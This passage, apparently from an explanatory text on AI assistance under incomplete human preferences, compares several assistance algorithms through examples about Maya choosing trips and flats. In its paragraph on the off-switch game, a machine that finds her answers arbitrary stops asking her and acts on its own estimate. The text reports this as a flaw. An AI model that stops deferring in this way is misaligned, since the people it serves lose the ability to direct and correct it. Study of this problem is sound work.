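| AssistanceZero | Treats whatever she builds as part of a plan she already has |
| Rob-ReL | Estimates the strength of a preference that she doesn't have |
| Nayebi's priorities | Waits for her decision, whatever it is based on |
| Vector payoffs | Leaves things as they are |

In the off-switch game, a machine that noticed how arbitrary a person's answers were would conclude that she was unreliable. In the flat example, her random answers made asking her less useful than acting without asking, so the machine would stop asking and rely on its own average estimate, although she had made no mistake.

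Rob-ReL instead has trouble with inconsistent choices. If Maya picks Lisbon over Barcelona one day and Barcelona over Lisbon the next, a reward function can fit both choices only by giving the two trips the same value. No reward function then fits the evidence with any margin, so the guarantee no longer applies. The algorithm would also treat the trips as equally good, though the small improvement test suggests they are not.

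Benavoli and colleagues' scheme comes closest to respecting Maya's lack of preference. It does so by favoring whatever is already in place, so if she had booked Barcelona first, she would keep it. This is often reasonable because people make plans around what they already have, but it is less helpful when the status quo is bad.

Suppose Maya's lease ends on Friday, and if the assistant does nothing she will have to sleep on a friend's sofa. The sofa is noisier and further from her office than either of the two flats she has seen, so she would accept whichever flat the assistant suggested first. That flat would replace the sofa as the status quo. The other flat couldn't then replace it, because one is quieter and the other is closer, so the order of the suggestions would decide where she lived. To avoid this, the assistant could show her both flats at once and tell her that neither is better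 in both respects. If she doesn't mind which one she gets, it can toss a coin with her permission.
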